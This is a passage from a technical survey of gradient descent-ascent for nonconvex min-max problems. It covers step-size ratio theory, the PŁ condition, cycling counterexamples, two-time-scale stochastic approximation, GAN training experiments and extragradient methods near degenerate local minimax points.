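The theorem guarantees a small gradient of φ, which can also occur at a maximum or a saddle point. For example, if f(x, y) = cos x − y²/2, then φ(x) = cos x, which has a maximum at the origin. A run that starts within ε of the origin meets the guarantee immediately.

The theorem also does not cover the last iterate. It bounds the average of G² over the run, so Lin and colleagues have the algorithm return an iterate chosen at random. They note that in practice people usually stop when the learning curve flattens. The guarantee applies only to x. To get a matching y, one can hold x fixed and run about κ log(1/ε) more ascent steps.

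Strong concavity does help to exclude wrong limits if y is unconstrained. Suppose that B is negative definite at a stationary point but S has a negative eigenvalue, so that φ curves downward in some direction. For λ ≥ 0, consider again the matrix from the eigenvalue analysis,

A − C(B − λI)⁻¹Cᵀ + τλI.

At λ = 0 the matrix equals S, which has a negative eigenvalue, and when λ is large it is positive definite. It is therefore singular at some positive λ in between, and that λ is an eigenvalue of J. This makes the point unstable at every step-size ratio, so a run from a random start with η below 1/L converges to it with probability zero.

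When f is concave in y but not strongly so, φ may have kinks. For example, if f = xy with y between −1 and 1, then φ(x) = |x|. Lin and colleagues therefore measure the gradient of a smoothed version of φ. As the target ε shrinks, the ratio in their theorem grows like 1/ε⁴ and the number of evaluations like 1/ε⁶. This result does not contradict the known divergence of GDA on bilinear functions, because y may keep changing a great deal even when x has almost settled. The 2025 version also covers functions f that have kinks themselves, as networks with ReLU units do. The number of evaluations is then about 1/ε⁶ with strong concavity and 1/ε⁸ without it.

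### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Strong concavity in y is a lot to assume of a neural network. Many later papers replace it with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition in y, which requires that for some μ > 0

½ |∂f/∂y(x, y)|² ≥ μ (φ(x) − f(x, y))

for all x and y, where φ(x) is the largest value of f over all y. If the gradient in y is zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so every stationary point in y is a global maximum. Strongly concave functions satisfy the condition with the same μ.

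The condition also allows functions that are not concave. Mourrat (2026) proves in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* that a smooth, non-constant function of a single variable y on a closed interval satisfies it exactly when the second derivative is negative wherever the first derivative is zero. Elsewhere the function may curve upward. With several variables, the maximiser need not be unique. For example, the function −(y₁ + y₂ − x)²/2 satisfies the condition with μ = 2, and every y with y₁ + y₂ = x maximises it.

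The PŁ condition preserves the part of strong concavity that the tracking argument needs. For η up to 1/L, one ascent step raises f by at least (η/2)|∂f/∂y|², which under the condition is at least ημ times the gap φ(x) − f(x, y). So with x fixed, each iteration multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ημ. This gap can replace the distance to r(x), which is no longer well defined. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* lists the existing guarantees for GDA under this condition. They all use a step-size ratio of order κ², where κ = L/μ, and with exact gradients they need order κ²/ε² evaluations, as in the strongly concave case.

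### A PŁ function on which the flow circles forever

If y satisfies the PŁ condition and x satisfies the corresponding condition for minimisation, any stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. One might expect GDA to find it at any ratio. Mourrat gives a counterexample with one x and one y, both between −1 and 1. The function satisfies both conditions and has a single stationary point at the origin. Close to the origin it equals

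γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2, with γ about 0.25,

so the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium and attracts nearby starts. Yet from an open set of starting points further out, the GDA flow with τ = 1 is periodic.

Mourrat builds the function from its level lines, the curves on which f is constant. Away from the origin, and up to a change of scale, he chooses them so that the quantity

E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴

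never changes along the GDA flow. The curves on which E is constant are closed loops around the origin, so a trajectory on such a loop goes round it for good.

Mourrat makes the function strongly convex in x by replacing f with e^{βf}/β for a large β. This keeps the same level lines and multiplies both gradients by the same positive factor, so the flow follows the same loops at a different speed. Reversing the order of play then gives a function that is strongly concave in y and satisfies the PŁ condition in x, and the flow still cycles at τ = 1. Gradient methods with a shared step size can therefore fail to converge from a distant starting point, even under Lin and colleagues' assumption.

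The example covers only the continuous-time flow at ratio 1. Its loops neither attract nor repel nearby trajectories. Mourrat expects a similar result for GDA with finite steps but leaves the proof to future work. Stretching y by √τ gives an example for any other fixed ratio, although this also raises κ. Earlier work had shown that, for a given function that satisfies both conditions, a large enough ratio leads to the equilibrium.

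### Ratios of smaller order than κ²

In October 2026, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* settled how large a fixed ratio must be under the PŁ condition in y. If κ is sufficiently large, the ratio is between 1 and a small constant times κ², and the step sizes are fixed in advance and never increase, then for every number of iterations T there is a function on which the squared gradient norm of φ stays above a constant times LΔ at all T iterates. This holds for both simultaneous and alternating updates, even without noise. The envelope φ in these examples is a convex quadratic, which is easy to minimise on its own.

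The construction starts at ratio 1, with two variables u for the first player and four variables, in two pairs a and b, for the second:

g(u, a, b) = √2 u·a − |a|² − ½|R(a, b)|².

For every a, some b makes R zero, so maximising over y removes R and leaves φ(u) = |u|²/2. Without R, the flow would spiral into the solution at u = 0. R is designed to push a away from its maximising value before y reaches the maximum. For a given u, that value is a = u/√2, which points in the same direction as u. On the cycle, a has the right length but stays at right angles to u. The gradient in x is √2a, so x also moves at right angles to u and circles the minimum of φ at a distance of 1. a and b rotate with x, and y never reaches the maximum.

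Unlike Mourrat's loops, this cycle attracts nearby trajectories, so it persists under small finite steps. During the larger steps at the start of the run, a fifth y variable holds x in place, and when those steps end, it brings y to the cycle.

To reach a higher ratio τ, we again stretch y relative to x by a factor of √τ. This multiplies the interaction between x and y by √τ, and any curvature in x alone by τ, relative to the curvature in y. But g is linear in u, so it has no curvature in x alone, and κ grows only like √τ. Convergence can therefore fail on a function with condition number κ at ratios up to order κ².

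The function depends on the ratio, the step sizes and the length of the run, so the result rules out a uniform guarantee. A smaller ratio may still work on a particular problem.

### Why κ² here and κ near a solution

Li and colleagues showed that a step-size ratio above κ is enough for convergence near any strict local minimax point. The results have different assumptions and goals.

| Result | Assumption on f | Goal | Ratio |
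|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Curvature bounds at one strict local minimax point | Converge to that point from nearby starts | Above κ is enough, and some functions need it |
| Lin and colleagues | Strongly concave in y everywhere | Reach an x where the gradient of φ is at most ε, from any start | Order κ² is enough |
| *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* | PŁ condition in y everywhere | The same | Order κ² is enough, and smaller orders have no uniform guarantee |

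The threshold κ relies on the interaction terms cancelling from the real part of every complex eigenvalue. This is enough to establish convergence near a solution, where the second derivatives are almost constant. Far from a solution, the second derivatives change along the path, so the cancellation is no longer enough. Under the PŁ condition, f may even curve upward in y at some of the points GDA visits.

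The cycling function shows that local convergence does not guarantee convergence from a distant starting point. At its solution, A is zero and B is negative definite, so GDA converges to it from nearby starting points at every step-size ratio, and τ* is zero. A run on the cycle still fails because it never comes near the solution.

That function is not concave in y. For functions that are strongly concave in y, the lower bound doesn't settle whether a ratio between κ and κ² would be enough for convergence from a distant starting point. Lin and colleagues say they have not shown their method to be optimal in any sense.

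### How the rate depends on the ratio

Once τ is of order κ², raising it further only slows the worst case. To see part of the reason, suppose φ has a long slope along which its gradient has constant length G. With η of order 1/L, each iteration moves x by about G/(τL) and lowers φ by about G²/(τL). If φ can fall by Δ before the slope ends, GDA spends about τLΔ/G² iterations on it. Taking G just above ε shows that, in the worst case, GDA needs at least on the order of τLΔ/ε² evaluations to bring the gradient down to ε, which matches the leading term in the upper bound of Lin and colleagues.

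Noise gives a second lower bound, which a larger ratio cannot reduce. Suppose that noise in the gradient shifts part of y by δ. While y readjusts, which takes a time of about κ/L, the shift pushes x off course by about κδ/τ. Descent on φ then needs a time of about τ/(Lκ) to remove this error, longer by a factor of τ/κ², and new errors keep arriving. With noise of variance σ², GDA needs at least order

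κ²LΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴

evaluations, whichever fixed ratio and non-increasing step sizes the user chooses. Known upper bounds match this at τ of order κ². The proof does not cover step sizes that rise and fall during the run, or negative ones.

An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, studied how the rate depends on the ratio for quadratic functions that are convex in x and concave in y. These have no downward curvature in x, so stability does not call for a large ratio. An and Lu run the flow with x at unit speed and y at speed τ, and prove that the squared distance to the solution, with the x part weighted by τ, falls at least as fast as

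constant × e^{−Λ min(1, τ) t},

where Λ depends on the function. Their method, hypocoercivity, comes from the study of gases. It applies when friction acts strongly on only some of the variables and the interaction passes motion from the others to them.

Above τ = 1, the guaranteed exponent stops growing, but y evolves faster as τ increases. A numerical method needs time steps of order 1/τ, so the number of iterations grows in proportion to τ. If we rescale time to balance the two speeds, the exponent is proportional to the smaller of √τ and 1/√τ. An and Lu conclude that the best ratio is of order 1.

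The constant in "order 1" can be large when the interaction is strong. For example, for x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, the exact rate in this rescaled time is highest at a ratio of about 400. The bound describes how the guarantee changes with τ for a fixed function, and is not a reason to use equal step sizes.

An and Lu found the same exponent, min(1, τ), for games in which each player chooses a probability distribution over strategies and receives a bonus for spreading it out. The underlying f must be strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y outside a bounded region, but inside that region it can be neither convex in x nor concave in y. Whether their proof applies at a given ratio depends on the shape of f and the size of the bonus.

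## Noisy gradients and the evidence from training image generators

Computing the exact gradient over a large dataset at every step would be too slow, so programs that train neural networks estimate it from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. With constant step sizes, this noise keeps GDA moving around a solution instead of converging to it.

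Larger mini-batches reduce the jitter, as does the older remedy of shrinking the step sizes during the run. Li and colleagues prove that, near a strict local minimax point and with τ ≥ 2κ, GDA with constant steps gets within ε of the point with high probability if the batch size grows roughly like 1/ε². In their bound, the total number of gradient evaluations grows like τ³, compared with τ² for quadratic functions. They do not know whether this difference is real or a product of their proof.

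### Two shrinking step sizes

Let aₙ be the step size for x at iteration n and bₙ the one for y. The theory of two-time-scale stochastic approximation requires

Σaₙ = ∞,  Σaₙ² < ∞,  Σbₙ = ∞,  Σbₙ² < ∞,  aₙ/bₙ → 0.

The sums are infinite, so the iterates can travel any distance to a solution. The effect of the noise dies out because the finite sums of squares keep its total variance finite. Under the last condition, the step size aₙ for x shrinks faster than the step size bₙ for y, so the ratio τ = bₙ/aₙ goes to infinity.

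A simple choice is aₙ = n^(−0.9) for x and bₙ = n^(−0.6) for y, which gives τ = n^0.3. More generally, aₙ = n^(−α) and bₙ = n^(−β) work whenever 1/2 < β < α ≤ 1.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate the theorem that Vivek Borkar published about such schedules in 1997. For a min-max problem, its other conditions are:

- The gradients of f change at a bounded rate.
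- The noise has mean zero, whatever happened earlier in the run, and bounded variance.
- With x held fixed, the flow in y converges from every start to a single point r(x), which changes at a bounded rate as x moves.
- The flow dx/dt = −∂f/∂x(x, r(x)) converges from every start to a single point x⋆.
- The iterates stay bounded.

Under these conditions, the iterates converge to (x⋆, r(x⋆)) with probability one. The flow in the fourth condition is gradient descent on φ, so the theorem is a noisy version of the argument from singular perturbation theory.

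Heusel and colleagues also quote Mokkadem and Pelletier's result on the speed of convergence. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in x shrinks like √aₙ and the error in y like √bₙ. For the schedules above, these rates are n^(−0.45) and n^(−0.3). The result requires the limit to be a strict local minimax point.

With a growing ratio, nobody needs to know the stability threshold τ*, because the ratio eventually exceeds it. But this can take a long time. With the schedules above, τ passes 10 after about 2,150 iterations and 100 only after about 4.6 million. Meanwhile, the step sizes for x shrink so much that they add up to 10.5 over the first 1,000 iterations and only 30 over the first million. Fiez and Ratliff report that such schedules often work badly in practice, with runs getting stuck at saddle points or making no progress.

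### A fixed ratio under noise

Fiez and Ratliff prove that the ratio does not have to grow. Their version uses one shrinking schedule for x, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and multiplies it by a constant τ for y. If τ > τ* at a strict local minimax point, a run that stays close enough to the point converges to it with probability one. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and the iterates follow the GDA flow with ratio τ, which the point attracts. (The last line of the theorem allows every positive τ, but the proof assumes τ > τ*, and −x² + 2xy − y²/2 shows that this is necessary.)

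This result replaces an unknown schedule with an unknown constant, because τ* depends on the solution. It also holds only near the solution. A bounded, noisy run that starts far away still follows the flow in the long run, and the flow may lead to a cycle.

### The two time-scale update rule for GANs

Heusel and colleagues applied Borkar's theorem to GAN training in 2017, before Jin and colleagues defined local minimax points. Their two time-scale update rule gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates (step sizes). They replaced the global conditions on the two flows with local ones because a neural network has many solutions. To help meet the local conditions, they suggested adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The requirement on the gradients excludes networks with ReLU units because those units have kinks.

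Heusel et al. concluded that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, but their conditions do not guarantee this. The conditions make x⋆ a local minimum of φ, whereas a local Nash equilibrium requires x⋆ to be a local minimum of f(x, y⋆). For f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2, both flows satisfy even Borkar's global conditions, yet the limit is the origin, which is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

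Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which became a standard score for image quality. A network trained to classify photographs processes both real and generated images. FID fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's internal activations for each set and measures the distance between the two Gaussians, so a lower score is better.

The table gives the best scores from the image experiments. DCGAN is an early GAN built from convolutional networks. WGAN-GP trains the discriminator to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. The ratio is the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's.

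| Model and images | Ratio | FID, unequal rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN (house numbers) | 1/10 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Unequal rates gave better scores in every row, but in the four DCGAN rows the generator had the larger rate, the reverse of what the theory recommends. Heusel and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the theory, because what matters is how much the generator disturbs the discriminator, which also depends on the losses, the architectures and the size of the gradients. Their argument is reasonable, since rescaling y changes the effective ratio, and their optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of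 its typical size. If the discriminator's gradients are typically 100 times smaller than the generator's, equal learning rates in Adam act roughly like τ = 100 in GDA. But this also means that the DCGAN results are not evidence for a large τ.

The WGAN-GP rows do not compare unequal steps with equal ones either, because the baseline, despite its equal rates, made five discriminator updates for each generator update, which is close to GDA with a ratio of 5. The new rule used one discriminator update per generator update, with a discriminator rate three times the generator's. It scored better in a similar training time, which suggests that one large step can separate the time scales more efficiently than five small ones.

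Heusel and colleagues also used a small example with noisy gradients, f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²), where a step-size ratio of 100 converged faster than equal step sizes. The origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium of this function, so it is stable at every ratio. The curvature there is 200 in x and −2 in y, and a ratio of 100 makes both variables converge at the same rate, so the faster convergence comes from this difference in scale rather than from the order of play.

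### What a gradient penalty changes

GAN objectives have a special structure near a perfect generator. The simplest example is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin introduced in 2018. All the real data are the number 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator multiplies its input by y. Up to a constant, the objective is

f(x, y) = −log(1 + e^(−xy)).

At the solution (x = y = 0), A and B are zero and C = 1/2. The eigenvalues of J are therefore imaginary at every ratio of step sizes, and GDA spirals outwards however much faster y moves.

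Penalising the discriminator for having a steep slope near the data fixes this. In this example the slope is y, so the penalty subtracts py²/2 from f, where p > 0 is its weight. This gives B = −p and S = 1/(4p), so the origin is a strict local minimax point. Since A = 0, the origin is also stable at every ratio.

Fiez and Ratliff extend this result to a broad class of GANs. Their main assumption, realisability, is that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and that the discriminator then outputs zero on and around the real data. They also assume that the discriminator can detect any small change in the generated distribution, and place mild conditions on the loss. With any positive penalty weight, such a solution is a strict local minimax point and is linearly stable at every ratio, except in directions where the weights change but the networks' behaviour does not.

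The proof relies on A being zero. Near the solution, the discriminator outputs zero for every image that the generator could produce after a small change, so the change does not affect f. The penalty makes B negative definite. If v is the y part of an eigenvector of J, the interaction terms cancel as they do at a strict local Nash equilibrium, and because A = 0, the real part of the eigenvalue has the same sign as v*Bv. This is negative unless v is zero, and v cannot be zero because the generator's displacement would immediately push y away from its equilibrium. All the eigenvalues therefore have negative real part, whatever τ is.

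The argument holds only if the discriminator has enough parameters. If x has n variables and y has m, the matrix S = −C B⁻¹ Cᵀ has rank at most m, so it can be positive definite only if m ≥ n. Fiez and Ratliff state a weaker necessary condition, m ≥ n/2.

The ratio still affects how fast the method converges. Fiez and Ratliff simulated the Dirac-GAN with a step size of 0.01 for x, so a higher ratio meant larger steps in y. The table gives the number of iterations needed to halve the distance to the solution in the long run, calculated from the eigenvalues.

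| τ | Penalty weight 0.3 | Penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 138 |
| 4 | 116 | 258 |
| 8 | 58 | 268 |
| 16 | 64 | 273 |

Raising τ to 8 speeds up convergence eightfold with the weaker penalty, but τ = 1 is the best of the four ratios with the stronger one. The penalty damps y but also limits how strongly y responds to x, so φ becomes flatter as p grows. Once y keeps up with x, the curvature S = 1/(4p) limits the speed, and a higher ratio cannot speed up convergence. At a weight of 0.3, GDA also converges faster at τ = 8, where it still circles the solution, than at τ = 16, where it no longer does.

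### Experiments that vary the ratio

Fiez and Ratliff then trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with learning-rate ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and penalty weights of 1 and 10, running each combination three times. The generator's learning rate started at 0.0001, and the discriminator's was that rate multiplied by the ratio. They computed FID every 10,000 updates, for 150,000 updates with the weaker penalty and 300,000 with the stronger one. They also averaged the generator's weights over recent updates, a common way to damp both noise and rotation.

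They report that a ratio above 1 can significantly improve FID and the stability of training, and that the best ratio depends on the penalty, as in the Dirac-GAN. In this design, a higher ratio also means a larger learning rate for the discriminator, so part of the benefit may come from faster learning. Their convergence theorem does not strictly cover these runs. The runs used RMSprop, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, and the stated learning rate shrinks by a factor of 1.005 per update, so its sum is finite.

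Li and colleagues found the opposite effect. They trained WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, taking one GDA step per network at each iteration. With both step sizes at 0.001, the generator learned quickly and produced acceptable images. When they cut the generator's step size to 0.0001 and 0.00001, giving ratios of 10 and 100, training was slower and the Wasserstein distance levelled off at a higher value.

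The two results are compatible. Fiez and Ratliff raised the ratio by speeding up the discriminator, while Li and colleagues raised it by slowing down the generator. Near a solution that is already stable at τ = 1, slowing x by a factor of 10 eventually makes GDA converge about ten times more slowly. A particular GAN may also need a much lower ratio than the worst-case κ. The gradient penalty may be one reason, although Fiez and Ratliff's theorem does not apply directly to WGAN-GP, whose penalty pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0.

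The theory of behaviour near a solution does not explain why the final distance was higher. The slower runs may not have finished, or they may have reached a different solution. The measurement could also contribute, because programs usually estimate the Wasserstein distance with the current discriminator, and a discriminator closer to its optimum gives a higher estimate for the same images. Li and colleagues also cite Farnia and Ozdaglar, who found that smaller ratios can help a trained model generalise to new data.

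Equal rates work much worse in other GANs. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, trained the same pair of networks on CIFAR-10 with several schedules. They limited the discriminator's slope by spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights, and used no gradient penalty. The table gives the mean FID for two common loss functions, over five runs of 100,000 generator updates each.

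| Schedule | Learning rates (discriminator, generator) | FID, original GAN loss | FID, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update each | 0.0002, 0.0002 | 83.4 | 80.3 |
| One update each | 0.0004, 0.0001 | 35.0 | 31.1 |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | 0.0002, 0.0002 | 17.5 | 13.5 |

A faster discriminator helps a lot here, but the ratio alone does not determine the result. The second and third schedules have similar effective ratios, 4 and 5, but very different scores. The third schedule had twice the generator learning rate and did five times as much discriminator training, each time on new samples. Kim and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding during training when to switch between the networks, which scored slightly better, at 15.9 and 13.2.

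The best schedule also depended on the loss. On an artificial dataset of 16 clusters, training with five discriminator updates per generator update failed to recover the clusters with either of these losses. With the hinge loss, one discriminator update per generator update worked reasonably well.

Other recent studies use no standard ratio. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) trains a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, using a rate of 0.0002 and one update each for the generator and discriminator. *Fast-Slow Co-advancing Optimizer* (2025) uses a learned controller that slows the discriminator when it improves too quickly for the generator to learn from it. A discriminator that separates real from generated images almost perfectly can leave the generator with very weak gradients. The theory covers behavior near a solution, so it does not capture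 this problem, which arises while the generator is still poor.

### Whether training reaches a local minimax point

These experiments can show which settings produce better images with a given network, optimiser and training budget, but not whether training ended at a local minimax point. FID depends only on the images, and the studies do not check the second derivatives at the trained weights. In several cases the scores do not come from the end of training, so the weights behind them need not be near any stationary point. Heusel and colleagues stopped when FID no longer improved, and saw it rise again in some models. Kim and colleagues took the best score from checkpoints 5,000 generator updates apart.

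*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) comes closer to a direct check. It records the weights of both networks while a GAN trains on MNIST, projects their path onto 40 dimensions, and estimates a Jacobian from it to classify the dynamics as stable or unstable. But stability at one step-size ratio does not identify a solution, because wrong points can be stable too. A better test would be to restart from the trained weights at several larger ratios, since a wrong point with invertible B becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough. But in a large network B may well be singular, and then a wrong point can remain stable at every ratio.

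## Solutions that unequal step sizes alone cannot reach

The results that make GDA converge near a solution once τ is large all require B to be invertible there. At a degenerate point B is singular, so f is flat to second order in at least one y direction, and the second derivatives no longer pull y back along it. Some problems are degenerate by design. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, point to fair classification, which minimises a classifier's largest loss over several categories. A standard formulation lets y choose nonnegative weights y₁, …, yₘ that add up to 1, and sets

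f(x, y) = y₁ℓ₁(x) + … + yₘℓₘ(x),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on category i. This function is linear in y, so B = 0 everywhere.

### Two functions on which every ratio fails

The simplest degenerate example is f(x, y) = xy, which has a local Nash equilibrium, and therefore a local minimax point, at the origin. The Jacobian J of the flow has rows (0, −1/τ) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i/√τ. The flow circles the origin on ellipses along which τx² + y² is constant. One iteration of GDA multiplies this quantity by exactly

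1 + η²/τ,

so GDA spirals outwards at every ratio and every step size. A larger τ only slows the spiral. With η = 1/2, the ellipse doubles in size about every 6 iterations at τ = 1 and every 555 at τ = 100. (Negative step sizes offer another way to make GDA converge on bilinear functions.)

On xy the finite step causes the divergence, since the flow itself stays on its ellipse. The function

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy

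is worse. When x = 0, f is 0 for every y. If x moves, the answer y = x/2 brings f back to 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. Here A = −2, B = 0 and C = 2, and J has determinant 4/τ and trace 2/τ. The trace is positive for every τ, so even the flow spirals outwards. This is the limit of a familiar case. If we subtract βy²/2 from f, with β between 0 and 2, the origin becomes a strict local minimax point that GDA reaches when τ > 2/β. As β shrinks to zero, this threshold goes to infinity.

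### The restricted Schur complement

When B is invertible, the curvature that x faces after y has responded is S = A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ. Chae and colleagues extended this to singular B. Suppose x moves by u. The move tilts f in the y directions by Cᵀu. If part of the tilt lies along a flat direction, y has no best answer to second order, because f keeps rising the further y goes. If the tilt lies entirely in the curved directions, which means that Cᵀu is in the range of B, the best answer is −B†Cᵀu. The pseudoinverse B† inverts B on the curved directions and sends the flat ones to zero. The curvature along u is then uᵀSu, where now

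S = A − C B† Cᵀ.

The restricted Schur complement S_res is the matrix S limited to these directions:

S_res = Uᵀ S U,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the u for which Cᵀu is in the range of B. If B is invertible, every u qualifies and S_res has the same eigenvalues as S. For −x² + 2xy no nonzero u qualifies, so S_res is an empty matrix, which counts as positive definite.

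Under Chae and colleagues' refined necessary condition, B is negative semidefinite at any local minimax point. S_res is also positive semidefinite if the point is calm, meaning that the response radius can be proportional to the distance x moves. Ma and colleagues, who introduced calmness, show that the calm and original definitions agree when y satisfies a weak sufficient condition for a local maximum.

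The proof needs calmness because it drops the terms beyond second order. Those terms are small compared with the squared movement of x and y together, but if y moves much further than x, they can outweigh the curvature in x. For example, take

f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy³ − y⁶.

For a given x, f is maximised at y = (2x)^(1/3), where its value is 3x². This value is smallest at x = 0, where the maximiser is y = 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. But when x = 0.001, the maximiser is y = 0.126, which is 126 times as far from 0, and this ratio grows without bound as x approaches 0. The only nonzero second derivative at the origin is A = −2, so S_res = −2 and the condition fails.

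Chae and colleagues define a strict non-minimax point as a stationary point where B has a positive eigenvalue or S_res has a negative one. A good method should avoid these points. The name is accurate only for calm solutions, since the origin in the last example is both a strict non-minimax point and a local minimax point.

### Eigenvalues of size 1/√τ

For invertible B, raising τ splits the eigenvalues of J into a fast group near those of B and a slow group near those of −S/τ. Flat directions add a third group. Rotate the y coordinates so that each direction is either curved or flat, and let C₂ be the part of C that belongs to the flat ones. If u is the displacement of x and v that of y in the flat directions, the interaction between them is

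du/dt = −C₂v/τ,  dv/dt = C₂ᵀu.

Differentiating the second equation gives d²v/dt² = −C₂ᵀC₂v/τ, the equation of an oscillator without friction. Its frequencies are σ/√τ, where σ ranges over the nonzero singular values of C₂.

Chae and colleagues' theorem makes this exact. Let x have n coordinates and y have m, and let r be the rank of B and q the rank of C₂. If S_res is invertible, then as τ → ∞

- r eigenvalues of J approach the nonzero eigenvalues of B,
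- 2q eigenvalues are ±iσ/√τ + o(1/√τ),
- n − q eigenvalues are −μ/τ + o(1/τ), where the μ are the eigenvalues of S_res, and
- the other m − r − q eigenvalues are zero at every τ.

One of their examples, f = x₁²/2 + x₂y₂ − (y₁ − y₃)²/2, has all four kinds of eigenvalues: −2, ±i/√τ, −1/τ and 0. The zero arises because f does not change when y₁ and y₃ shift by the same amount, so the solutions form a line.

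The leading term of the oscillating eigenvalues is imaginary, so stability depends on the next term. If the σ are all different, the real part is −uᵀSu/(2τ) to leading order, where u is the unit vector along which x oscillates. (For −x² + 2xy this gives 1/τ, which is exact.) GDA multiplies the squared size of such an oscillation by about

1 − (η/τ)uᵀSu + (η²/τ)σ²

per iteration. It therefore converges at large τ only if uᵀSu > ησ² for every oscillation, assuming that the other eigenvalues are stable. Upward curvature in x can supply the missing friction. For x²/2 + xy − y⁴, a degenerate function with a local minimax point at the origin, uᵀSu = σ = 1, and GDA converges for every η below 1. On xy, uᵀSu = 0 and GDA fails. When the inequality is reversed in any oscillation, Chae and colleagues prove that GDA with η below 1/L and large enough τ converges to the point only from a set of starts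 with zero volume.

### Extragradient with two step sizes

With unequal step sizes, extragradient uses η for y and η/τ for x in both the trial step and the actual update. Near a stationary point, one iteration multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by

1 + ηλ + η²λ²,

where GDA has 1 + ηλ. On xy the squared modulus of this multiplier is

1 − η²/τ + η⁴/τ²,

which is below 1 whenever η < √τ. A step along the tangent to a circle always ends outside the circle, and this is why GDA diverges. The gradient at the trial point has turned slightly inwards, and the turn more than makes up for the overshoot. On this function a shared step size would do, and a higher ratio only slows convergence. Other solutions still need the ratio, as they do under GDA.

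For a small, nearly imaginary eigenvalue, the extra term η²λ² reverses the sign of the step-size error. The squared growth factor becomes about

1 − (η/τ)uᵀSu − (η²/τ)σ²,

and the condition for convergence at large τ becomes uᵀSu > −ησ². Extragradient can thus tolerate some downward curvature in x, and a larger η lets it tolerate more.

Chae and colleagues' stability theorem assumes that L bounds the curvature of f and that the full Hessian is invertible at the stationary point. It uses a number s₀, the largest limit of Re λ/|λ|² over the oscillating eigenvalues as τ grows. If the σ are all different, s₀ is the largest value of −uᵀSu/(2σ²). The theorem states that two things are equivalent:

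- B is negative semidefinite, S_res is positive semidefinite and s₀ < 1/(2L).
- There is some η⋆ below 1/L such that, for every η between η⋆ and 1/L, extragradient is linearly stable at the point for all large enough τ.

The lower limit on η is unusual, because a smaller step normally makes a method more stable. Here the damping comes from the second-order effect of the step, which must outweigh the destabilizing effect of the curvature in x. If the whole matrix S is positive semidefinite, not just its restriction, the curvature has no destabilizing effect and every η below 1/L works.

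A companion theorem shows that the set of starting points from which extragradient converges to a given strict non-minimax point has zero volume. It requires that B or S_res be invertible at that point, that η < (√5 − 1)/(2L), or about 0.62/L, and that τ be large enough. If there are finitely many such points, one value of the ratio τ works for all of them. The bound on η keeps ηL(1 + ηL) below 1, which makes the Jacobian of the update invertible everywhere, so the usual argument for zero volume applies.

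The function −x² + 2xy falls outside the stability theorem. There uᵀSu = −2 and σ = 2, so η must exceed 1/2. The norm of the Hessian is L = 1 + √5, or about 3.24, and the theorem requires η to be below 1/L, or about 0.31. The exact condition for convergence is

τ(2η − 1) > 2η + 4η² + 8η³.

No ratio satisfies this if η is 1/2 or less. Larger steps can work on this function, for example η = 1 with τ = 20, although no step size works for τ below about 13.6. Larger steps work here only because f has no sharper curvature elsewhere. If we add an independent variable y₂ through the term −3y₂²/2, extragradient converges in y₂ only if η < 1/3, so no combination of η and τ works.

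### A longer look ahead for y

In Kim and Kim (2024), in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, the remedy is to change where the method evaluates the gradient in y. An alternating method evaluates it after x has moved by its own step, of size η/τ. Kim and Kim evaluate it at a point that x would reach with the much longer step η/√τ. The method uses this look-ahead point only to compute the gradient, while x itself still moves with step η/τ. Both halves of each extragradient iteration do this:

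u = x − (η/τ) ∂f/∂x(x, y)

v = y + η ∂f/∂y(x − (η/√τ) ∂f/∂x(x, y), y)

new x = x − (η/τ) ∂f/∂x(u, v)

new y = y + η ∂f/∂y(u − (η/√τ) ∂f/∂x(u, v), v).

Near a stationary point, the look-ahead replaces B by B − (η/√τ)CᵀC. In a flat direction, this acts like a downward curvature of ησ²/√τ, which damps the oscillation. The destabilising effect of the curvature in x is only of order 1/τ, so the damping exceeds it whenever the ratio τ is large enough. An ordinary alternating step would supply damping of order 1/τ, which may not be enough. An explicit penalty on y of order 1/√τ would also stabilise the oscillation, but unlike the look-ahead, it would move the stationary points.

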